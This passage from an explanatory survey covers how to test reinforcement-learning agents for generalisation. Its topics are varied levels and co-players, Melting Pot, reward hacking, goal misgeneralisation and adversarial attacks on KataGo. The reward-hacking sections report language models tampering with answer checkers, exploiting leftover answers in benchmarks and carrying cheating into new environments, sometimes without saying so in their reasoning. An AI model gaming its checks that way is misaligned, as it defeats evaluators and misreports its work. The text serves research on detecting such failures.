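Training can create such an agent if each opponent appears only on certain levels, so the program should draw the level and the opponent independently. Measuring the extra loss takes more data than measuring one gap, since the estimate combines the errors of four averages.

### Varied levels and varied co-players in four games

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the effects of both kinds of variety in the same four games:

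- In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples, which regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Each player gains by picking greedily, but the group does better if everyone holds back.
- In Traffic Navigation, eight players hurry to their destinations and lose reward when they collide.
- In Overcooked, two cooks make soup together.
- In Capture the Flag, two teams of two try to take each other's flag.

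The first experiment varied the number of training levels from 1 to 10,000 in tenfold steps. Copies of a single agent controlled every player during training. In all four games, scores on 100 held-out levels rose with the number of training levels, and the generalisation gap was close to zero at about 1,000 training levels.

The extra levels sometimes cost the agents some skill on the levels they had trained on. These are the Elo ratings for Capture the Flag, from matches between agents with different numbers of training levels:

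| Training levels | Rating on a level all had trained on | Rating on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 |

In Capture the Flag, agents trained on 100 levels were the strongest on the shared training level. Overcooked had a similar pattern, with the best scores on its shared level at 100 and 1,000 training levels. On held-out levels, more training levels always helped in Capture the Flag. The opponents in these matches came from separate training runs, so the last column tests new levels and new opponents together. Training on more levels improved play in that test without any variety in training opponents.

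In HarvestPatch, the highest individual scores went to agents that had trained on one level and then joined a group that had trained on 10,000. The lowest went to agents that had trained on 10,000 levels and then joined a group that had trained on one. Training on many levels may have made agents more restrained, allowing a greedy newcomer to exploit them. If so, an agent's high score on new levels in this game may depend more on the other agents than on its own skill.

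McKee and colleagues then varied the co-players, training populations of 1, 2, 4 or 8 agents, and also 16 in Capture the Flag. To measure variety they introduced expected action variation, which is roughly the chance that two random members of the population would act differently in the same situation. It compares the probabilities that two policies, π₁ and π₂, give to each action a in state s, using the total variation distance

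½ Σ |π₁(a | s) − π₂(a | s)|,

where the sum runs over all actions. If one agent goes left 70 percent of the time and right 30 percent, and another goes left 20 percent and right 80 percent, the distance is 0.5. The measure is 0 if all members act alike and 1 if they never do. It works in any game, though different actions may lead to the same outcome, as McKee and colleagues acknowledge.

Larger populations were more varied in all four games, but they improved play in only two. In Capture the Flag, the rating rose from 751 with one agent to 936 with two, 1,123 with eight and 1,145 with sixteen. Play in Overcooked also improved, mostly between one agent and two. In HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation, population size had no detectable effect on play, though five runs per size could have been too few to detect a modest one.

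These population experiments trained and tested the agents on a single level, so they don't show whether varied co-players help on new levels, or whether the two kinds of variety work better together.

### Melting Pot and its contest

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests that place agents with unfamiliar co-players. Each test, or scenario, combines a substrate (the map, objects and rules) with a background population of agents that the developers trained in advance. The agents under test, called the focal population, can train on the substrate without limit but don't meet the background population until the test. The original version had more than 80 scenarios on 21 substrates.

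The focal agents are the majority in some scenarios and have to cope with a few strangers, while in others they are a minority and have to fit in with the strangers' customs. A third type has no strangers, only copies of one focal agent, which exposes agents that rely on others to do part of the work. Leibo and colleagues trained an "exploiter" directly on each test scenario as a rough upper limit on performance and used random play as a rough lower limit. The exploiters didn't always score highest. In King of the Hill, for instance, the background players were so strong that an agent training against them had trouble learning, while the other agents got evenly matched practice through self-play.

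Several agents scored well in training but badly with unfamiliar players. In two games about coordination, Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on the group's average reward instead of their own. With two of the learning algorithms, these agents did about as well in self-play as selfish agents, but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had trained only with cooperators, so players who didn't cooperate could exploit them.

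*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) states that its test assumes agents already know the substrate. Melting Pot therefore measures only the effect of new opponents, and a good score is no evidence that an agent can handle a new map.

A 2023 contest showed that people can overfit to such a test even when the co-players are hidden. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that 23 teams reached the final, which had 51 held-out scenarios on four substrates. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline. The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training an agent. The rules included ways to tell its own side from the background players, and the team refined them by watching how they performed.

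The top two teams did very well on a few substrates and badly on others, which a ranking by substrate would have penalised. High scores also often came at the background players' expense. In one video, two focal agents kill the only background agent and then share its territory. This was a good strategy because the score counted only the focal agents' reward. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the final scenarios were too similar to the 22 public ones. Information about the final scenarios also leaked, since for ten days teams could see their scores on 12 of the 51 and adjust their entries.

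In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results using labels for what each scenario demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For each entry, they estimated the chance of success with and without each demand. Higher-scoring entries were better mainly at scenarios without these demands, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The researchers suggest that leading teams may have targeted scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage, but acknowledge that the leading entries may instead have been more competent in general. The analysis covers only 7 of the 16 labelled demands and leaves out entries whose scores their model predicted poorly.

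The organisers have since run a successor contest for language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the contest, which tests whether these agents can keep cooperating with unfamiliar partners in new social situations.

### Can varied levels replace varied partners?

Building a good opponent pool takes work, while a level generator can supply new levels with almost no effort. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) argue that practice on varied levels also teaches an agent, to a large extent, to handle new partners. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), trains an agent by self-play on a newly generated level in each episode, with no partner pool.

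The first test used a small game called Dual Destination, in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn reward when they stand on different green squares. Agents trained by self-play on one fixed layout learn a habit, such as red going up and blue going down, which fails with a partner that has the opposite habit. CEC agents trained on layouts with shuffled starting points and squares, and never saw the fixed layout. With partners from other training runs, they scored 0.931 on the fixed layout, where the best possible score is about 0.955, and 0.966 on 100 other new layouts. FCP agents, which trained with a varied population on the fixed layout, coordinated with new partners there better than plain self-play agents did, but failed when the layout changed.

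In Overcooked's five standard kitchens, CEC agents did better with new partners than FCP and E3T agents did, even though the CEC agents had never trained in those kitchens and the others had. (E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner acts partly at random and the agent learns to predict its moves.) In 100 new kitchens, the FCP and E3T agents scored zero. These agents and their partners had each trained in a single kitchen, so the scores show that varied levels are necessary, but not that varied partners are useless.

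Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method, cross-environment co-play (CECP), first trains six partners in the same way as CEC and keeps early, middle and late versions of each. It then trains a new agent with these partners on varied levels. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires predicting what its partner will do.

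The full two-by-two test, with familiar or new goal positions and familiar or new partners, used a foraging game in which two agents earn reward by reaching the same goal, out of two, and staying there. Every method did well when both the goal positions and the partner were familiar. Plain self-play and FCP failed when the goals moved. CEC coped with new goal positions, but its score dropped with new partners. When both were new, CEC scored about half as much as CECP.

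The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two small games require different things of a partner. In Dual Destination the agents have to split up. When positions are shuffled, one agent is often nearer to one of the squares, so the agents can use the layout to work out who should go where. In the foraging game the agents have to agree on one of two equally good goals. A rule such as "take the goal further left" works on every layout, so training on new layouts doesn't remove it, but agents from another training run may have learned to take the goal further right. Similarly, new valuations don't correct the buyer that learned to halve the opening price of a seller that always asks twice its limit, because halving works at any valuation.

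If separately trained agents agree on a goal about half the time, they should score about half as much on average as agents that always agree, which is roughly what Zhang and colleagues found. This calculation is rough, but an experiment by Jha and colleagues is consistent with it. They added two pink squares to Dual Destination and rewarded the agents for standing on opposite squares of either colour. The agents now had to agree on a colour, and CEC's score with new partners fell to 0.404 on the fixed layout and 0.446 on new ones. FCP still scored lower, at 0.251 and 0.005 respectively.

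Overcooked falls somewhere in between. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that agents often fail there because a stranger leads them into situations they have never seen, even when the two have compatible plans. They trained ten agents separately by self-play and, at ten points in training, paired them up and collected situations from their games. Each agent then continued self-play from those situations. Compared with ordinary self-play, this raised the average score with strangers in the Counter Circuit kitchen from 59 to 140 and shrank the gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners from 104 to 44. In Forced Coordination, the gap shrank from 61 to 8. Varied kitchens probably help CEC agents in the same way, by exposing them to more situations. However, the situations in this experiment came from pairings within the same group of runs that later supplied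 the strangers, so the agents might have done worse with other strangers.

Gessler and colleagues then designed six kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe and must pass it on. Training from varied situations helped a good deal in one of them, where a cook can infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses. In another it made no real difference. Agents trained this way scored 165 with their usual partner and −16 with strangers, compared with 164 and −12 after ordinary self-play. Each pair had invented its own signals, and training in more situations doesn't teach an agent what a stranger's signals mean.

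Agents can form different conventions even in the standard kitchens. Zhang and colleagues found that in a ring-shaped kitchen, some CEC agents prefer to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. CECP did better than CEC with new partners in the five standard kitchens and in 100 others. Neither had trained in any of these kitchens.

Several differences besides partner variety could explain part of CECP's lead. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered its scores. CECP also used far more training, with 3 billion steps each for the six partners and the final agent. In cross-play, each method's agents play with others trained by the same method, so a CECP agent's partner is also good at adapting, while a CEC agent's partner may adapt poorly.

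The test with people avoids this last problem, because every method had the same kind of partner. In two kitchens, 73 people played one round with an agent from each of six methods. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, including CEC, and people rated it the most adaptable. The test didn't include E3T, which had scored higher than CEC in the earlier study by Jha and colleagues, with 80 people in the same two kitchens, although people preferred playing with CEC. E3T had trained in those kitchens, so only its partners were new, whereas both the partners and the kitchens were new to CEC.

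Combining the two kinds of variety can also lower performance. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partners to CEC, the average score with new partners in the five standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. The combined method also reached only about half of CEC's training reward in the same time. They suggest that it needed a larger network and longer training.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, train an agent without a separate partner pool. They block some of the game's states to create virtual versions of it, which expose the agent to a wide range of poor partner behaviour. They report strong results with unfamiliar partners, including people.

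## Reward hacks that held-out seeds and new opponents do not catch

New seeds and new opponents expose an agent only if its behaviour earns less when they change. Suppose a faulty reward adds a bonus. The agent's score is then the value of what it really achieved, V, plus the bonus, B, and the gap between familiar and new conditions is

Gap = (V_familiar − V_new) + (B_familiar − B_new).

If the fault is present on every level and with every opponent, and the agent collects the same bonus each time, the second bracket is zero. The gap is the same whether the bonus makes up 1 percent of the score or 99 percent. This is how the signer in the bargaining game kept the same score in all four cells. A bonus that depends on one opponent's quirk disappears when that opponent is replaced, so the customer-service agent that had come to rely on one simulated customer did worse with another.

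Even if a fault is present on every level, an agent can score higher on its training levels than on held-out ones if it has only memorised how to exploit the fault on the training levels. Adding training levels would then close the gap by teaching the agent to exploit the fault on any level.

### When the reward ranks policies wrongly

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded by the game's score learned to circle a lagoon for points. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers had included the game in an internal racing benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. But the game gives no points for progress along the course, and circling earned more than finishing. On a course without a lagoon, the agent might have scored less, which would have looked like ordinary memorisation. Counting finished races would have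 shown, even on the original course, that the score did not reflect finishing.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which an agent receives for steps towards its goal. Such a reward can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that it is based on the change in some measure of progress. If the measure is distance along the course and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a boat that circles loses as much as it gains, whereas it can keep gaining points from targets that reappear.

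Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. The proxy reward is the one used in training, and the true reward measures what the designer wants. If J_proxy and J_true are a policy's average scores under each, the two rewards are hackable when there are policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the reward but makes the outcome worse. In the boat race, π finishes and π′ circles. In the bargaining game, suppose the item is worth 50 to the buyer and 80 to the seller. The bargainer (π) makes no deal and gets nothing. The signer (π′) pays 90 and loses 40, but a bonus of 50 brings its reward to 10. The averages in the definition can cover every level and opponent in the game, so adding more levels or opponents doesn't make a hackable reward safe.

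Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms.

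That changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic and kitchen every day is worth 2 to the owner and gives the robot a reward of 1. Cleaning the attic and bedroom on 90 percent of days, and nothing on the other days, is worth only 1.8 to the owner but gives the robot a reward of 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if all policies are allowed, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

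Nearly every practical reward is therefore hackable, but an agent won't necessarily hack it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that training would almost certainly never find, such as a dishwashing agent that solves climate change and earns little reward for it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the condition too restrictive and proposes a threshold instead. In the notation above, the version that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives is

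J_true(π_proxy) < J_true(π_ref),

where π_ref is a reference policy and π_proxy is the best policy under the proxy. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward when the agent follows the reference policy, which rules out rewards that nobody would sensibly use. Researchers can test something close to this by measuring the true outcome before and after training. But an agent that earns most of its reward by cheating would not count as a reward hacker if its true score also rose slightly.

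### Hacks that carry over to new tasks

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) give a language model an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checks its answer. The model can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. The task has two rewards, and the researchers can measure both exactly. The training reward depends on passing the check. The other depends on whether the model solved the original puzzle, and the researchers never use it in training.

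Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then had the other models imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. About 1.2 percent of these solutions were cheats, which remained because the researchers had filtered the solutions by whether they passed the check. Several models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and their rewards rose as they solved fewer puzzles honestly. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated 96 percent of the time when it always chose the most probable next word, and 85 percent when it sampled. A Llama model of similar size hardly cheated.

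New puzzles would not have exposed this cheating, because each one had the same vulnerable check. The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming benchmarks not used in training.

Benchmarks and training tasks can share a fault even when different people build them. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers usually make large programming tasks from real bug fixes in public software, and that careless preparation can leave the answer in the environment. Training then reinforces finding the answer as readily as working it out. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models exploited leftover answers in two sets of training tasks and in two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. These exploits could have inflated both training and evaluation scores. The developers have since removed the leftover answers and protected the test files.

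Hacking can also carry over to environments built quite differently. In 2026, researchers trained two large open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks with loopholes that the models weren't told about. Both learned to cheat. In held-out environments with a different structure, they tried to cheat much more often than before training, and succeeded more often. In one of these environments, a trained model found loopholes that the researchers hadn't anticipated.

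The transfer was inconsistent. The models failed to cheat in some environments that resembled their training tasks, often because they tried one idea and then stopped. The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to maximise reward. Nearly all the training tasks involved software, which may have limited the transfer. Even so, a high score in an unfamiliar environment is poor evidence of honest work if that environment also has loopholes.

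*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a related experiment with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and a subset of the same training environments. Some versions of the model first went through character training, which is meant to instil particular rules or values. Tests on held-out tasks showed that these versions still learned to hack.

The tendency to transfer reward hacking to new exploits differs between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train models on examples of 13 types, then tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35 percent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. When EleutherAI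 instead tried reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen 3 models, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also fail when the reward is sound, because it has learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation. Unlike a reward hacker, such an agent scores badly even by the training reward once the situation changes.

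Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun so that the character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore lead to the same result whatever the level's seed. Training on thousands of levels closed the gap between training and held-out scores, but nobody could tell from those scores which goal the agents had learned.

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They also made the wall at the end permeable to test whether the agent's goal was "go right" or "go to the wall". The agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which supports "go right".

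An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so this test needs its own baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.1 percent of them, compared with 55.5 percent for a script that only moved or jumped to the right. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small lead probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. Their method compared unlabelled images from the new levels with the training data, then asked a person which of two possible goals was intended. It got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels, so many of the coins the ordinary agent missed could be reached.

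Sometimes the training reward doesn't determine which goal is right. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Both choices fit the training reward, so the designer has to decide whether colour or shape matters before calling either a failure.

A test needs levels that Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call "distinguishing" in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the substitute goal falls short on the intended one. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

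Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that 1 percent of levels distinguish the intended goal from the substitute. A policy that always pursues the substitute loses nothing on the other 99 percent, so its average score is at most 0.01 below the best possible, which gives training little signal to correct it. Held-out levels from the same generator don't help much, because only about 1 percent of them distinguish the two goals. A set of 200 would contain two such levels on average, and none about 13 percent of the time.

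The test has to include cases where the intended goal and its substitute call for different actions. A researcher can list the features that always accompany reward in training, such as the coin's position, and then build levels in which each one varies on its own. Opponents can be varied in the same way. If every seller in the bargaining game opens 30 above its limit, a buyer that seeks the largest discount also gets the lowest price. A new seller that opens 30 above its limit but concedes more slowly would not reveal which goal the buyer had learned. If the item is worth 80, a seller that opens at 150 and comes down to 85 would reveal it, because a buyer that seeks the largest discount would accept the offer and lose money.

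Including some distinguishing levels in training also helps, but the share needed varies. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of CoinRun levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another CoinRun experiment, in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied three maze games and found that training with ordinary random sampling needed about 10 percent distinguishing levels in two games and 1 percent in the third.

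Abdel Sadek and colleagues also automated the search for such levels. Their program favours levels with high regret, which is the best possible score minus the agent's score. In a maze where the cheese usually lay in one corner, agents trained with every version of this method learned the right goal even when only 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. But the program has to estimate the best possible score, and in a game with keys and chests, poor estimates led one version to do worse than random sampling. The search also can't find a kind of level that the generator never produces, unless it can create one by editing other levels.

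### Opponents trained to find a weakness

An agent can do well on average against a pool of opponents and still have a serious weakness, as PhasenBott did in rock-paper-scissors. A good average does not limit how badly the agent can lose to an opponent outside the pool.

The Go program KataGo learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo's network and trained other programs solely to beat it. These programs could query the network, and they played only legal moves.

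Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Training it took 0.13 percent as much computation as training KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule that prevented this mistake, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained a new attacker against the patched version of KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched version playing without search, and more than 97 percent of games against the original playing with enough search to be superhuman. KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before it lost the ring. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker lost to human amateurs, so it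 was beating KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing better Go. A human expert learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but further training brought its win rate back up to 47 percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table shows how often new attackers won, and how much the defending program searched before each move:

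| Defence | New attacker | Attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | New type of attack | 91% | 512 |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Variant of the ring attack | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
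| Different network design (vision transformer) | Variant of the ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

The program that went through nine rounds could beat all the earlier attackers in its series, so it would have scored excellently against a pool of them. But the separately trained attacker beat it using less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the program. The defence had some effect, because that attacker won only 4 percent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move.

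Training an agent against a varied population can also make it harder to exploit. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested this in two simple games. In laser tag, attackers generally needed more training to beat an agent that had trained against a larger population, with up to 80 opponents. In the other game, using more than two opponents brought no significant improvement. Training against 80 learning opponents takes 81 times as much computation as self-play for the same number of steps by the main agent.

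These experiments are from 2022 to 2024, and newer programs may be harder to beat. They still show why it is useful to add a trained attacker to a fixed pool of opponents. The attacker's win rate is only a lower limit on how badly the agent can lose. In the nine-round experiment, three defenders looked robust because their attackers had got stuck during training, but the final attacker beat all of them. Searching for attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training the defences.

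### Checks to add

Each of these failures calls for a different check, and every check can miss something:

| Failure | Added check | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is faulty on every level | Measure the true outcome separately | It may be expensive or contain errors of its own |
| Cheating carries over to new tasks | Include tasks that can't be passed honestly | It covers only the kinds of cheating that those tasks allow |
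| The agent pursues a substitute goal | Build levels that separate the two goals | Someone has to think of the substitute, or a program has to find it |
| No opponent in the pool exploits the agent's weakness | Train an attacker against the finished agent | A failed attack doesn't prove that the agent is safe |
| Nobody has anticipated the problem | Read a random sample of episodes | Rare problems may not appear, and readers may not recognise them |

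In the bargaining game, the true outcome can be determined from the contract prices alone, but true outcomes are rarely this easy to measure. Khalifa and colleagues chose arithmetic because a computer can check the answer exactly, and they note that true rewards are often difficult or impossible to compute. The measure must also play no part in training or checkpoint selection. Otherwise the agent is partly optimised for that measure, and exploiting its faults can be rewarded.

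A program can pass an exploitable checker and fail a secure one because of an ordinary bug, not a reward hack. EleutherAI scored programs with both kinds of checker, and many of the differences came from genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable checker missed.

Tasks that can't be passed honestly avoid part of this problem. *It's Just a Small Weapon* uses ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so a pass shows that it prioritised passing the tests over following the instructions. A low pass rate is less informative, because Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b cheated in some unfamiliar environments but not others.

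The rarer the cheating, the more episodes a researcher has to read to find it. If an agent cheats in a share h of episodes, the chance of seeing at least one case in n random episodes is 1 − (1 − h)^n. If it cheats in 1 percent of episodes, reading 100 gives a 63 percent chance of seeing a case, and reading 300 gives a 95 percent chance.

The sample should include episodes that passed automatic checks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a manual review of 400 submissions that an automatic rule had labelled as hacks, and all 400 labels were correct. This is good evidence that the rule rarely labels legitimate submissions as hacks, but it doesn't show how many hacks the rule missed.

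Reading a model's written reasoning can make cheating easier to spot, but not with every model. In the 2026 experiment with hackable programming tasks, GPT-OSS 120b often wrote that it was going to cheat before doing so. The researchers never saw Kimi K2.5 do this, even when it cheated.
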